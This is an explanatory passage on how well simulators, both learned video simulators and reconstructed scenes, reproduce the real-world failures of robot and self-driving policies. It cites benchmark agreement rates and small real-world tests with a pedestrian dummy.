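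Simulated and real runs don't always agree. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) compared pairs of simulated and real runs, which had the same outcome between 56% and 91% of the time, depending on the policy. In 57 of the 67 pairs that disagreed, the robot succeeded in simulation and failed in reality, partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to push away. A search in that simulator would probably not have found this cause. *X2Real* (2026) found the opposite on one task. A policy placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real attempts but never in simulation, where a clumsy first attempt could fold the legs of the glasses and leave the policy in a situation it had never seen. On another task, success rates were high in both settings, but the robot succeeded in different ways.

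A simulator can correctly predict how often a robot fails but not how it fails. Suppose a real robot fails 40 of 100 runs, 30 by dropping the object and 10 by picking the wrong one. If it also fails 40 of 100 runs in simulation, but with 10 drops and 30 wrong objects, the simulator predicts the success rate perfectly. An engineer who relied on it would focus on object selection, even though drops cause most of the real failures.

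*SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly for a learned video simulator. The simulator is a network trained on 381 hours of recordings of a robot clearing a table. It generates the next camera images from the previous ones and the robot's actions, without computing physics, and the policy then acts on the generated images. The researchers ran seven versions of the policy π0.5 on the real robot and in the simulator, using 36 or 37 matched starting positions for each version. People who did not know which videos were real judged whether the robot went for the right object, lifted it and put it in the right place. Each failed run was classified by the first of these steps that went wrong.

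The correlation between real and simulated success rates was 0.929. The simulated run had the same type of outcome as its real counterpart much less often:

| Outcome of the real run | Simulated runs with the same outcome |
|---|---|
| Wrong object | 61% |
| Failed to lift | 80% |
| Failed to place | 31% |
| No failure | 53% |
| Average of the four | 56% |

These were the best results of the four video simulators compared; the other three averaged between 36% and 45%. Still, about seven in ten placing failures would not recur in the simulator, even before an engineer changed anything in the scene. Nearly half of the successful runs would also fail in the simulator, making it hard to tell whether adding a suspected cause did any harm. Some mismatch is unavoidable, because a real robot would not always repeat the same outcome from the same start. A second set of real runs would show how much,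 but Tseng and colleagues do not report one.

The categories also describe steps of the task, not causes of failure. If a robot failed to lift a cup in reality because of glare, and in the simulator because the generated cup changed shape, the two runs would count as a match. A learned video simulator has no setting for removing shadows. A tester could edit the shadow out of the first image, but the network might bring it back or change something else in later frames.

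### Replaying real failures in reconstructed scenes

Engineers can also start from a real failure and rebuild its surroundings in simulation. Many recent systems use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, colored, semi-transparent blobs fitted to photographs. A program can render the blobs from new viewpoints, so the vehicle can leave its recorded path and still receive realistic images. *Cam2Sim* (2026) uses this technique to turn real recordings into scenarios for the driving simulator CARLA. A tester can then replay the recorded path or let the driving software take over. *Cam2Sim* does not yet reconstruct moving objects, so a tester would have to add a pedestrian separately.

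Salsabil and Elbaum (*TRACE*, 2026) instead rebuilt 52 crashes in CARLA from written reports in US government records. They took the road layout from map data and had a language model infer where the vehicles started. This reproduces the geometry of a crash, but a report can't show what a camera would have seen, so the method is more useful for testing planning than for finding a misleading shadow.

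There has been little testing of how well reconstructed scenes reproduce failures. *Instant NuRec* (2026) presents a fast reconstruction method and reports that five driving policies rank in the same order in its scenes as in those made by a slower method. This result only compares two kinds of reconstruction with each other, and the order could be the same even if the policies failed in different places. Before testing a suspected cause in a reconstructed scene, an engineer should run the scene unchanged several times and check that the vehicle fails at the same point and in the same way as it did on the road.

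Luo and colleagues, who built their pedestrian scenes by inserting people and vehicles into reconstructed streets, also tested ReCogDrive on a full-size car with a pedestrian dummy. The original policy passed safely in 1 of 5 attempts. A version trained on recorded expert drives passed in 4 of 5, and a version with further closed-loop training passed in 2 of 5, although in simulation the closed-loop version had the higher safe-pass rate (86% against 43% for the expert-trained version). With five attempts each, even the difference between 1 and 4 could easily be chance. The speeds are better evidence. When the dummy appeared, the original policy was typically driving at 3.98 m/s, which left 1.9 seconds before the car reached the dummy's path. The expert-trained version was typically driving at 2.87 m/s, which left 3.6 seconds. Its improvement in simulation had also come from slowing down early.
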